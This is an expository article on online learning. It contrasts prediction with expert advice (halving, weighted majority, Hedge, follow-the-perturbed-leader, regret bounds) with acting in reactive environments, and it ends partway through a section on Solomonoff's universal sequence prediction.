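# Prediction with expert advice and learning to act: why predicting a sequence is easier than acting in an unknown environment

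## Predicting a sequence and acting in an environment

Prediction with expert advice is a machine learning framework for making a long series of forecasts without knowing beforehand whose advice to trust. At each step the learner collects recommendations from a set of experts, makes a forecast, and then sees the outcome. The field's main result is that a well-designed learner's total loss is hardly more than that of the best expert in the set. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to make the learner do badly.

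When learning to act, the learner also consults experts and makes one choice per step, but its choices can alter what it faces later. The guarantee for prediction therefore does not hold in general. Weaker guarantees hold under assumptions about how the environment responds.

### Guessing the next symbol

In daily weather forecasting, for example, the forecaster has the *history*, the record of past weather $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$, before day $t$. The forecaster announces a guess $a_t$, sees the actual weather $x_t$, and incurs a *loss*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the guess was, given the outcome.

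The *environment* is whatever produces the weather. In the probabilistic version of the problem it is a rule $\mu$ that assigns each possible outcome a probability,

$$\mu(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}).$$

That expression does not include the forecaster's guesses. As Hutter writes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it."

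The guess still matters to the person who makes it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives the example of a walker choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The choice doesn't affect the weather, but it does determine whether the walker gets wet if it rains. Suppose that carrying an umbrella brings a loss of 0.2 in any weather, getting soaked a loss of 1, and walking without an umbrella in the sun no loss. The walker should then take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%.

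The walker's choice today doesn't affect tomorrow's weather or options, so each day is a separate problem, and the smallest expected loss for the year is the sum of the smallest expected losses for the days. A greedy rule, which minimizes the expected loss of the current step and ignores the rest, is therefore optimal if the walker knows the probabilities. A walker who doesn't know the probabilities only has to learn how the weather behaves, and sees the same evidence whatever they carry.

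### Acting, with consequences

A chess player who drops a rook on move 12 plays every later move without it. Here the learner chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $x_t$ whose probability may depend on everything that has happened so far, the learner's own actions included:

$$\mu(x_t \mid a_1 x_1 \dots a_{t-1} x_{t-1}\, a_t).$$

The history now contains actions as well as observations. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action given the history, possibly at random. The policy and the environment take turns, so the probability of a whole history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations.

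Researchers more often count *rewards* than losses in this setting. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, and Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, switch between the two for convenience. Rewards can be very sparse. A chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every move before the end, so if move 12 was the blunder, the player can't tell from the reward for that move.

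The greedy rule fails here, even for a player who knows exactly how the environment works. Such a player has to look ahead. For each action available now, the player averages over the observations that might follow, assumes the best next action after each of them, averages again, and continues to the end of the game. In symbols, with $\ell_t$ for the loss at step $t$ and $n$ for the last step, the optimal action is

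$$a_t = \arg\min_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \min_{a_n} \sum_{x_n} (\ell_t + \cdots + \ell_n)\; \mu(x_t \dots x_n \mid \text{history},\, a_t \dots a_n).$$

The minima and sums must alternate because each later action can depend on the observations before it. If $\mu$ does not depend on the actions, and each loss depends only on the current action, the nested expression reduces to the greedy rule.

This lookahead may take too much computation to be practical, but it requires no learning when $\mu$ is known. When $\mu$ is unknown, the agent has to learn, and even the meaning of "optimal" becomes unclear, as Ryabko and Hutter (2008) note in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. A policy that is excellent in one environment may be terrible in another, and the learner doesn't know which one it is in.

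### Passive and reactive environments

An environment is *passive* if the learner's actions do not affect its future observations, and *reactive* if they may. Weather forecasting is passive, while chess and medical treatment are reactive. Ryabko and Hutter also describe the rewards of a passive environment as independent of the actions, but that can't be meant literally, since their main example rewards only accurate predictions.

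Whether an everyday decision is mainly a prediction problem depends on the scale of its effects. De Farias and Megiddo, in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, compare a driver who picks a route to work with an airline that sets its fares. One car has a negligible effect on future traffic, so the driver's problem is essentially one of prediction. The airline's prices can affect the whole market, so its problem also involves control.

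Predicting traffic can also mean acting on it. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys forecasts like this, which influence the outcome they predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

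That result shows that forecasts can still be accurate, but they still affect the environment. A forecaster with influence can reduce its error by learning how people behave, or by steering them toward behavior that is easier to forecast. Calling a task "prediction" therefore doesn't show that the environment is passive, since a forecast that has no effect in a private notebook may change what people do if it reaches a million phones.

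### Experts, adversaries and feedback

An *expert* is any rule that recommends a prediction or an action at each step, given the history so far. It can be an elaborate weather model or a one-line rule such as "always predict rain". The *master algorithm* is the learner that combines the experts' recommendations or chooses which expert to follow. Its goal is to perform as well as the best expert on the list, whichever that turns out to be, even if none of the experts is good.

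Many results about master algorithms make no probabilistic assumption about the environment. Their proofs allow the losses to be set by an adversary, who may be malicious. It matters how much the adversary may take into account, and *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines this exactly. The adversary writes down a list of loss functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ before play begins, but each $f_t$ takes as its input the learner's entire sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Writing the list in advance does not limit the adversary, because each function can already contain a response to every possible course of play.

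An *oblivious adversary* is restricted to functions that depend only on the current action, so $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ reduces to $f_t(a_t)$. An *adaptive adversary* has no such restriction. The weather behaves like an oblivious adversary, and a chess opponent like an adaptive one. The word "adversary" is slightly misleading, since an adaptive adversary may play any strategy, including a friendly one.

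Problems also differ in the feedback the learner gets. With *full information*, the learner finds out at each step what every expert would have lost. Forecasters usually have full information, because once it has rained, anyone can score all of yesterday's forecasts, including the ones nobody followed. With *bandit feedback*, the learner finds out only the loss of the action or expert it chose, like a gambler who sees the payout only of the slot machine he plays. This distinction is independent of whether the environment is passive. In the driver's case, the environment is passive because one car does not affect the traffic, yet a driver who takes the bridge never learns how long the tunnel would have taken.

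### A game that punishes greed

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is about the smallest example in which all of this matters. In the traditional story, two suspects are interrogated separately. Each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by giving evidence against the other. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own. With the payoffs that Poland and Hutter use, the learner's reward in each round is as follows.

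| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 4 | 1 |

(To turn these rewards into losses between 0 and 1, subtract each from 4 and divide by 4.)

Within a single round, defecting always earns more than cooperating: 4 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, an expert that always cooperates earns 3 each round, for a total of 300. An expert that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103.

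Against tit-for-tat, the learner receives 3 points in the first round, when the opponent always cooperates, and in every round that follows its own cooperation. It receives 1 more point in any round in which it defects. Defecting therefore gains 1 point immediately but loses 3 in the next round, and a greedy learner considers only the immediate gain. The best possible total is 301, which the learner gets by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, when there is no later round in which to lose points.

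Suppose instead that the opponent plays from a list of moves prepared in advance. Whatever the list contains, defecting now earns exactly 1 more point per round than cooperating, so "always defect" finishes 100 points ahead of "always cooperate". The payoffs are the same as before, but the ranking of the two experts is reversed. A learner that has only ever defected can't tell which opponent it faces, because it has seen one cooperation followed only by defections, which either tit-for-tat or a prepared list could produce.

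### Where the contrast comes from

Researchers reached this point from at least two directions. Hutter started from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts sequences by giving simple explanations more weight than complicated ones. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, wrote that Solomonoff had solved the induction problem for unknown distributions, but only where the agent cannot influence the environment. Hutter's longer *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* sorts familiar tasks by this criterion. Sequence prediction and classification reduce to induction, while game playing and optimization do not. Optimization belongs in the second group because the searcher's choice of which point to try determines what it learns, even though the search doesn't change the function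 being minimized.

Master algorithms are usually judged by regret, the gap between the learner's result and that of the best expert. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, De Farias and Megiddo (2003) observed that the usual calculation of regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it makes sense only if those moves don't depend on the learner's. In their example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a master algorithm of the usual kind with an always-defecting expert on its list learns to defect forever, even against tit-for-tat. Arora and colleagues credit Merhav and others with pioneering work on this problem in 2002, but describe the problem as largely overlooked in the decade that followed.

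The standard terms are now *external regret*, which holds the opponent's moves fixed, and *policy regret*, which accounts for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) starts from this distinction. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same game under different payoffs, where mutual defection yields 0.2 per round and a pair of tit-for-tat players gets 0.6.

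Ryabko and Hutter call passive prediction in unknown environments "comparably easy". The qualifier matters because, as they point out, for any predictor some deterministic sequence makes it wrong at every step, so no learner can predict all sequences well. The guarantees in prediction are therefore relative to a benchmark, such as the best expert on a given list, and that expert may itself do badly.

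Even this relative guarantee is harder to achieve when an agent has to act, for three reasons. First, the agent sees only what followed from the action it took, and has to infer what would have followed from the alternatives. Second, comparing the agent with an expert it didn't follow means comparing it with a hypothetical history, in which the environment might have responded quite differently. Third, some mistakes are irreversible, so an agent can fall into a trap before it has had any chance to learn that it exists.

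## How a master algorithm combines experts in a prediction task

Suppose sixteen experts predict "rain" or "dry" every morning, and one of them will never be wrong, but nobody knows which. A master algorithm that uses the *halving rule* keeps a list of the experts who have made no mistakes and predicts whatever most of them predict. Whenever the master is wrong, at least half of the experts on the list were wrong too, and it removes them. The list can halve only four times before the perfect expert is the only one left, so the master makes at most four mistakes, however long the forecasting goes on. With $N$ experts, it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which is 19 for a million experts.

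If no expert is perfect, the list eventually empties and the halving rule can no longer make a prediction. The *weighted majority* algorithm, which *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) describes alongside the halving rule, avoids this by never removing anyone. Each expert starts with weight 1. The master chooses the prediction with more total weight behind it, and each expert who was wrong loses a fixed fraction of its weight.

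Take that fraction to be one half. When the master errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part halves, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After $M$ mistakes by the master the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. An expert with $m$ mistakes still has weight $(1/2)^m$, which can't exceed the total, and solving for $M$ gives

$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

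If the best of the sixteen forecasters makes 100 mistakes, the master algorithm makes at most 250. A smaller penalty for each mistake lowers the factor from 2.41 toward 2, but never below 2.

### Why the master must randomize

No deterministic master can improve on the factor of 2 in the worst case. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and the only other expert always predicts dry weather. An adversary who knows the master's rule can work out each morning's prediction and make the weather do the opposite. After 10,000 days the master has made 10,000 mistakes. Exactly one expert is right each day, so the better one has made at most 5,000. Whatever deterministic rule the master uses, this adversary can make its regret at least half the number of rounds.

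A master that picks an expert at random avoids this problem. The adversary may know the probabilities, but must choose the outcome without knowing which expert will be drawn. If the master predicts rain with probability one half, its expected number of mistakes in that round is one half, whether or not it rains.

The master doesn't need random draws if it can average the experts' predictions. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1993) let the master predict a number $p$ between 0 and 1 and define its loss as $|p-y|$, where $y$ is 1 for rain and 0 for dry. This loss equals the chance of error if the master instead predicted rain with probability $p$, so a guarantee for one version carries over to the other. Averaging also works for any other loss that is convex in the prediction, because the loss of an average is then no more than the average of the losses. Randomization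 is necessary when the master must choose a single expert or give a yes-or-no answer.

### Hedge and its proof

*Hedge*, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, is the standard randomized master. Write $\ell_{t,i}$ for the loss of expert $i$ in round $t$, a number between 0 and 1, and $L_{i,t}$ for the expert's total loss up to and including round $t$. In round $t$ Hedge follows expert $i$ with probability

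$$p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{j,t-1}}}.$$

Every expert starts with weight 1, and after each round $t$ the master multiplies expert $i$'s weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$. The larger the *learning rate* $\eta > 0$, the faster a failing expert's weight shrinks, and the less evidence it takes for the master to drop that expert.

The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}$, known as a *potential*, which starts at $W_0 = N$. The potential must fall a lot if the master loses a lot, but it can't fall far if even one expert does well.

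First, the fall in one round. Let $\bar\ell_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}$ be the master's expected loss in round $t$. From the definitions,

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \ln \sum_i p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}.$$

Regard the right-hand side as a function of $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$ its value is 0 and its slope is $-\bar\ell_t$. Its second derivative is the variance of the experts' losses under a reweighted distribution, and a quantity that stays between 0 and 1 has variance at most $1/4$. Taylor's theorem then gives

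$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta\,\bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

This inequality is Hoeffding's lemma. Adding it up over $T$ rounds, with $\bar L_T$ for the master's total expected loss, yields

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \le -\eta\,\bar L_T + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

Now the other side. The total weight is at least the weight of any one expert, so $W_T \ge e^{-\eta L_{i,T}}$ for every $i$, and therefore

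$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L_{i,T} - \ln N.$$

Putting the two together and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\bar L_T - L_{i,T} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the price of starting out ignorant and the second is the price of reacting to noise. They are equal when $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the regret against the best expert is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

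For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is 0.047. One extra unit of loss reduces an expert's weight by about 4.6%, and an expert 100 units behind the leader has less than 1% of the leader's weight. Each of the two terms in the regret bound is about 59, so the regret is at most 118, or 0.012 per round. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263, because it depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. The bound grows with the square root of $T$, so the bound per round tends to zero.

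The proof makes few assumptions about the task. The master needs every expert's loss in every round to update the weights, but, as Poland and Hutter point out, it doesn't need to see the outcome itself. The losses must lie in a known bounded range, or the variance could be arbitrarily large. If the range has length $B$ instead of 1, the bound is $B$ times larger. $L_{i,T}$ is what expert $i$ would have lost on the outcomes that actually occurred. It doesn't account for how those outcomes might have changed had the master followed expert $i$.

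### How close the bound is to the best possible

Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather, and the two experts again always say "rain" and "dry". Any master then makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 days. The coin will rarely come up exactly even, so the better expert makes about 40 fewer mistakes on average. Every master therefore has at least this much regret on some sequence. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that the best strategy, if it knows $T$, has exactly this much regret on every sequence, which Thomas Cover had proved earlier. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 59 with two experts over the same period.

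The gap between Hedge's bound and the optimal regret narrows as the number of experts grows. Greenstreet, Harvey and Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, note that $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ is asymptotically optimal when $T$ and $N$ both go to infinity. For small numbers of experts, mathematicians have been solving the game exactly, and *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) describes the current state of that work. With five experts, the optimal regret over a long game is about $0.69\sqrt{T}$, compared with $0.90\sqrt{T}$ from Hedge's bound, or about 69 instead of 90 over 10,000 rounds.

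The adversary's best strategy is simple with up to five experts. With up to four, the adversary ranks the experts by their record so far and tosses a coin to decide whether to favor the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones. With five, the coin decides between the first- and third-ranked experts and the other three. For six or more, Calder and Drenska proved that no fixed grouping by rank is optimal throughout the game. The optimal adversary for six experts is still unknown, but this matters little in practice because Hedge's guarantee doesn't depend on it.

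For easier losses, the regret bound may not depend on $T$. If the master predicts a number between 0 and 1 and its loss is the squared error, then $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is a concave function of the prediction for $\eta \le 1/2$. When the master predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions, the term $\eta^2/8$ therefore drops out of the one-round inequality, and the regret is at most $2\ln N$. With sixteen experts, that is about 5.5 units of loss over any number of rounds. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2018) gives the general form of this bound.

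### Following the perturbed leader

The master can do badly if it follows whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far, which is a more obvious strategy than weighting all the experts. Suppose one expert's losses run 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other's run ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and both keep alternating. The first expert leads after the first round but loses 1 in the second, which puts the other expert in the lead just before it loses 1 in the third. This pattern continues, so over 10,000 rounds the master loses at least 9,999, while each expert loses about 5,000.

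James Hannan's remedy, from 1957, was to add random noise to the experts' scores before choosing the leader. Kalai and Vempala gave a simpler proof and a better bound in 2003, and Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, extended the method to learning rates that change over time and to infinite lists of experts. In their version, for a list of $N$ equal experts, the master draws a positive random number $q_i$ for each expert from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and follows the expert with the smallest value of

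$$L_{i,t-1} - \frac{q_i}{\eta}.$$

The analysis uses an imaginary master that is given the current round's losses before it chooses. Without noise, this master would have no regret, which follows by induction. Suppose its total loss through round $T-1$ is no more than that of the best expert at that point. Then it is also no more than the total, at that point, of the expert that will be best after round $T$. The master follows that expert in round $T$, so its total after round $T$ is no more than that expert's. The noise adds at most $\ln N/\eta$ to the master's regret over the whole game.

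The real master chooses without access to the current losses, so it may pick a different expert than the imaginary master. Because each loss is at most 1, the current round can shift an expert's score relative to the others by at most 1. For an exponential distribution, a shift of that size changes the probability that an expert comes out on top by a factor of at most $e^{\eta}$. The real master's expected loss therefore exceeds the imaginary one's by at most $\eta$ per round, or $\eta T$ in all. With $\eta = \sqrt{\ln N/T}$, the regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

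That is 333 in the running example, nearly three times Hedge's 118. Part of the gap comes from a looser calculation. When Hutter and Poland express both bounds in terms of the best expert's loss instead of $T$, the perturbed leader's bound is only a factor of $\sqrt 2$ worse, though they see evidence that this remaining difference is real. The method's advantage is that its proof stays short when the learning rate varies.

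### Longer lists and prior weights

Nothing in Hedge's proof requires the experts to start out equal. Give expert $i$ a prior weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to at most one, and start the potential at $\sum_i w_i$ instead of $N$. The same two inequalities now give

$$\bar L_T - L_{i,T} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w_i} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

Equal weights of $1/N$ give the old bound. The list can also be infinite, since infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum. For example, to forecast a series by fitting a polynomial to it, we could use one expert for each degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights $w_i = 1/(i(i+1))$, which sum to one. The bound is looser for experts further down the list, because $\ln(1/w_i)$ grows, but it is finite for every expert. For the thousandth expert, $\ln(1/w_i)$ is about 13.8, the same as for each expert in an equally weighted list of a million.

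Tuning is harder than before because the best $\eta$ depends on the weight of the expert that turns out to be best. If the master sets $\eta = \sqrt{8/T}$ for all experts, the regret against expert $i$ is at most $\sqrt{T/8}\,(\ln(1/w_i)+1)$, with the logarithm outside the square root. For the thousandth expert over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 524, whereas an $\eta$ tuned for that expert would give 263. Hutter and Poland avoid most of this extra regret with a hierarchy. They group the experts by prior weight, run one perturbed leader inside each group, and run another on top that treats the groups as its experts. The regret then grows like $\sqrt{T\ln(1/w_i)}$, up to lower-order terms. Because the master can't score infinitely many experts every round, they also let the less favored ones enter the game later.

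A long list is also useful when no single expert is good throughout. Suppose that one of the sixteen forecasters is best in the first part of the period and another in the second. György and colleagues treat each possible schedule of switches as an expert. With at most one switch in 10,000 rounds, there are about 2.4 million schedules, and Hedge's bound for a list of that length is 271. Most of their paper is about getting similar guarantees with far less computation than keeping 2.4 million weights would require.

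### When nobody knows how long the game will last

The tuned learning rate depends on $T$, which a forecaster seldom knows in advance. A fixed rate doesn't work, because the term $\eta T/8$ in the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. If a master tuned for 10,000 rounds runs for a million, its regret bound is about 5,950, compared with 1,177 for a master tuned for a million.

The simplest fix is to restart the master at the beginning of each block of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, tuning $\eta$ afresh each time. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) notes that this *doubling trick* multiplies a square-root bound by $2+\sqrt 2$, or about 3.4. Each restart also discards everything the master has learned.

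Shrinking the rate gradually is better. With $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, György and colleagues obtain a regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$ at once, which is 167 in the running example. The rate has to fall because, at any fixed rate, the regret from overreacting to individual rounds keeps growing, while the regret from not knowing at the start which expert is best does not. If the rate falls too fast, however, the master will be unable to shift its weight away from a bad expert that did well early. The constant 2 is chosen for the worst case, and *From Many Models, One* (2025), which applies these methods to macroeconomic forecasts, warns that it may be too cautious when nobody is trying to defeat the forecaster.

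*Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact optimal regret for two experts when the master does not know $T$. It is about $0.65\sqrt{T}$, compared with $0.40\sqrt{T}$ when the master knows $T$. For long lists of experts, the effect of not knowing $T$ was unclear for some time. As of 2022, the best known bound was still $\sqrt 2$ times Hedge's tuned bound, according to *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice*. An algorithm that Cai and colleagues published in 2026 closes this gap. Calder and Drenska report that it needs no horizon and that its regret at every time $T$ is at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ times a factor that tends to 1 as $N$ grows. This factor converges slowly, so with sixteen experts the improvement may not be visible.

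### Doing better on easy sequences

A regret bound in terms of $T$ grows with the number of rounds, even when the best expert makes few mistakes. If the best expert has a small total loss $L^*$, a suitably tuned Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{L^*\ln N} + \ln N$. *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses* (2026) gives the same bound for the perturbed leader and cites a proof that it is asymptotically optimal. If the best forecaster has a total loss of 100 over 10,000 rounds, the regret is around 20, up to a constant factor, compared with 118 from the bound in $T$. The master doesn't need $L^*$ in advance, because it can set the learning rate from its own loss so far.

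If the losses in each round are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the best expert is better than the rest by an average of $\Delta$ per round, Hedge with a shrinking learning rate has regret of order $\ln N/\Delta$, which does not grow with the number of rounds. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) attributes this result to Mourtada and Gaïffas.

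Recent work tries to combine two such improvements in one algorithm. The first is a regret bound that depends on the variance of the regret from round to round, so rounds in which all experts do equally well add nothing to it. The second is a bound on the regret against the top fraction $\epsilon$ of the experts, with $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ in place of $\ln N$, which helps when many experts are near-copies of each other. Yoav Freund asked in 2016 whether one algorithm could have both, and Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that none can under the usual definition of variance. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) achieves both with a different weighting of the variance, once the total variance exceeds $\ln N$.

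*A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) proves a similar bound in about a page. Squint avoids choosing a learning rate by averaging over all rates between 0 and ½, and the proof again shows that a potential never increases. Luo's version also accepts arbitrary prior weights and puts $\ln(1/w_i)$ inside the square root without a hierarchy. These guarantees have larger constants than Hedge's. For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 88 if the accumulated variance is 100 but 619 at the maximum of 10,000, so plain Hedge is the better choice for a forecaster who expects the worst case.

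### Opponents who react

Hedge's guarantee holds against an oblivious adversary and also against an adaptive one, which can respond to the master's earlier picks. This is because each inequality in the proof holds for any losses, whether or not they depend on what the master did before. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) states the bound for an adversary that may even see the probabilities $p_t$ before setting the losses for round $t$. Only the random draw for the current round must stay hidden from the adversary, which could otherwise give the chosen expert a loss of 1 and the others 0.

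Hutter and Poland proved more generally that, under full information, any bound on expected loss that holds against every oblivious adversary also holds against every adaptive one, provided that the master draws fresh randomness in each round. Their proof works backwards from the last round. The master's choice in any round depends on the experts' past losses and on fresh randomness, but not on which experts it picked before. Those earlier picks have already added to the master's loss and don't affect its later choices, so an adversary gains nothing by remembering them.

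Both conditions are necessary. If the perturbed leader draws its noise once at the start and reuses it, an adaptive adversary can gradually infer the noise from the master's choices and then predict every move. Fresh noise also makes the master's actual loss more likely to be close to its expected loss. On a fixed sequence where the expected loss is 5,000, the probability that the actual loss differs from this by 274 or more is at most 1.4%. Under bandit feedback, the master's past picks determine which losses are revealed to it, so they affect its later choices and the equivalence fails.

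The result concerns only external regret. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no external regret, because no fixed choice would have scored higher against the moves its opponent actually made. The learner would still have scored far higher by always cooperating.

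## Universal sequence prediction

A master algorithm predicts nearly as well as the best expert on its list, but it can still predict badly if every expert is bad. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed what amounts to a list of every computable probability distribution over sequences, with more weight on those with short descriptions.

Solomonoff's predictor averages a list of hypotheses about where the data come from. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence, whereas an expert only has to recommend a guess. The predictor's guarantee is relative to someone who knows the true probabilities from the start, and it holds if the true distribution is on the list.

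### The Bayes mixture

Take any list of hypotheses $\nu$, finite or infinite, and give each one a prior weight $w_\nu > 0$, with the weights summing to at most one. The *Bayes mixture* is the weighted average of their probabilities:

$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x_1 \dots x_n).$$

To forecast the next symbol, the predictor divides the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the history so far.

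Suppose there are two hypotheses about the weather, each with weight ½. Under one it rains every day, and under the other a fair coin decides. The mixture initially gives rain a probability of 75%. Three rainy days in a row have probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so after them the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of constant rain and the forecast rises to 94%. After ten rainy days it is 99.95%. A single dry day then rules out constant rain, and the forecast is 50% from then on.

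Hedge works the same way if its learning rate is 1 and a hypothesis's loss in each round is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. With this *log loss*, the weight $w_\nu e^{-L_\nu}$ equals $w_\nu\,\nu(x_1 \dots x_n)$.

### Weights from description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, but the shortest program for a typical record of a million coin tosses is about as long as the record.

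The complexity $K(\nu)$ of a hypothesis is likewise the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities, and Solomonoff's prior weight is

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

These weights sum to at most one as long as no program is the beginning of another. Suppose we toss a coin to choose each bit of a program. The chance of producing a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, and since the same series of tosses can't produce two different programs, their chances add up to at most one.

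*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces this rule to two older principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the data, so every hypothesis gets some weight. William of Ockham preferred simple theories, so shorter programs get more weight.

The coin tosses also lead to a second definition, the probability that a universal computer's output begins with $x$ when its input is random bits. This probability equals the mixture's probability for $x$ up to a constant factor.

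No program can reliably determine which other programs define a probability distribution and which get stuck partway. Solomonoff's list therefore also includes partly defined hypotheses, whose probabilities may sum to less than one. Their only drawback is that they take up some of the prior weight.

### Why the mixture learns

Everything follows from one inequality. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If $\mu$ is the true distribution and is on the list, then

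$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

for every sequence. This property is called *dominance*. The mixture may give what actually happens a lower probability than the truth does, but never by more than a factor of $1/w_\mu$, however long the sequence gets.

Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, uses dominance to limit the total error of the forecasts. The proof measures the gap between the true and the forecast probabilities at step $t$ by their *relative entropy*,

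$$d_t = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}) \,\ln \frac{\mu(a \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})}{\xi(a \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})},$$

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It is the expected logarithm of a ratio of probabilities for one symbol. Multiplying those ratios over all $n$ steps gives the ratio for the whole sequence, so their logarithms add up to a single logarithm. With $\mathbf{E}$ for the expectation under the true distribution,

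$$\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbf{E}[d_t] = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_1 \dots x_n)}{\xi(x_1 \dots x_n)}\right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The last step uses dominance. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the total error stays below the same bound even over an infinite sequence.

Relative entropy is at least the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, so the total expected squared error is also at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Infinitely many squared errors can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

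For example, an environment whose shortest description is 100 bits long has a weight of $2^{-100}$, so $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is only about 69.3. If each day is either rainy or dry, a forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01 for rain and 0.01 for dry weather, or 0.02 in total. The expected number of days on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is then at most 69.3/0.02, or about 3,470, over an unlimited period.

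The bound doesn't determine when those days occur, so some may come late. Hutter points out in the 2009 survey of open problems that the predictor is less reliable at steps whose number is easy to describe. After 999,999 ones, for example, the hypothesis that the pattern breaks at step one million has a fairly short description, so the predictor must assign it some probability.

Convergence with probability one also allows exceptions with total probability zero. Researchers had believed that the predictor converges on every sequence that passes all computable tests of randomness. According to Hutter, the published proof had a gap that nobody can close, because the predictor can fail to converge on such a sequence.

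### From probabilities to losses

The number of mistakes is easiest to bound when the true environment is deterministic. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol that the mixture considers most likely. Whenever it is wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and, by dominance, can't fall below $w_\mu$. The predictor therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ mistakes, which is 100 for a 100-bit environment. The halving rule has the same bound when all $N$ hypotheses have weight $1/N$.

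In a random environment even someone who knows $\mu$ makes mistakes, and the question is how many more the predictor makes. Hutter proves that if the informed forecaster makes $E$ errors on average, the predictor makes at most

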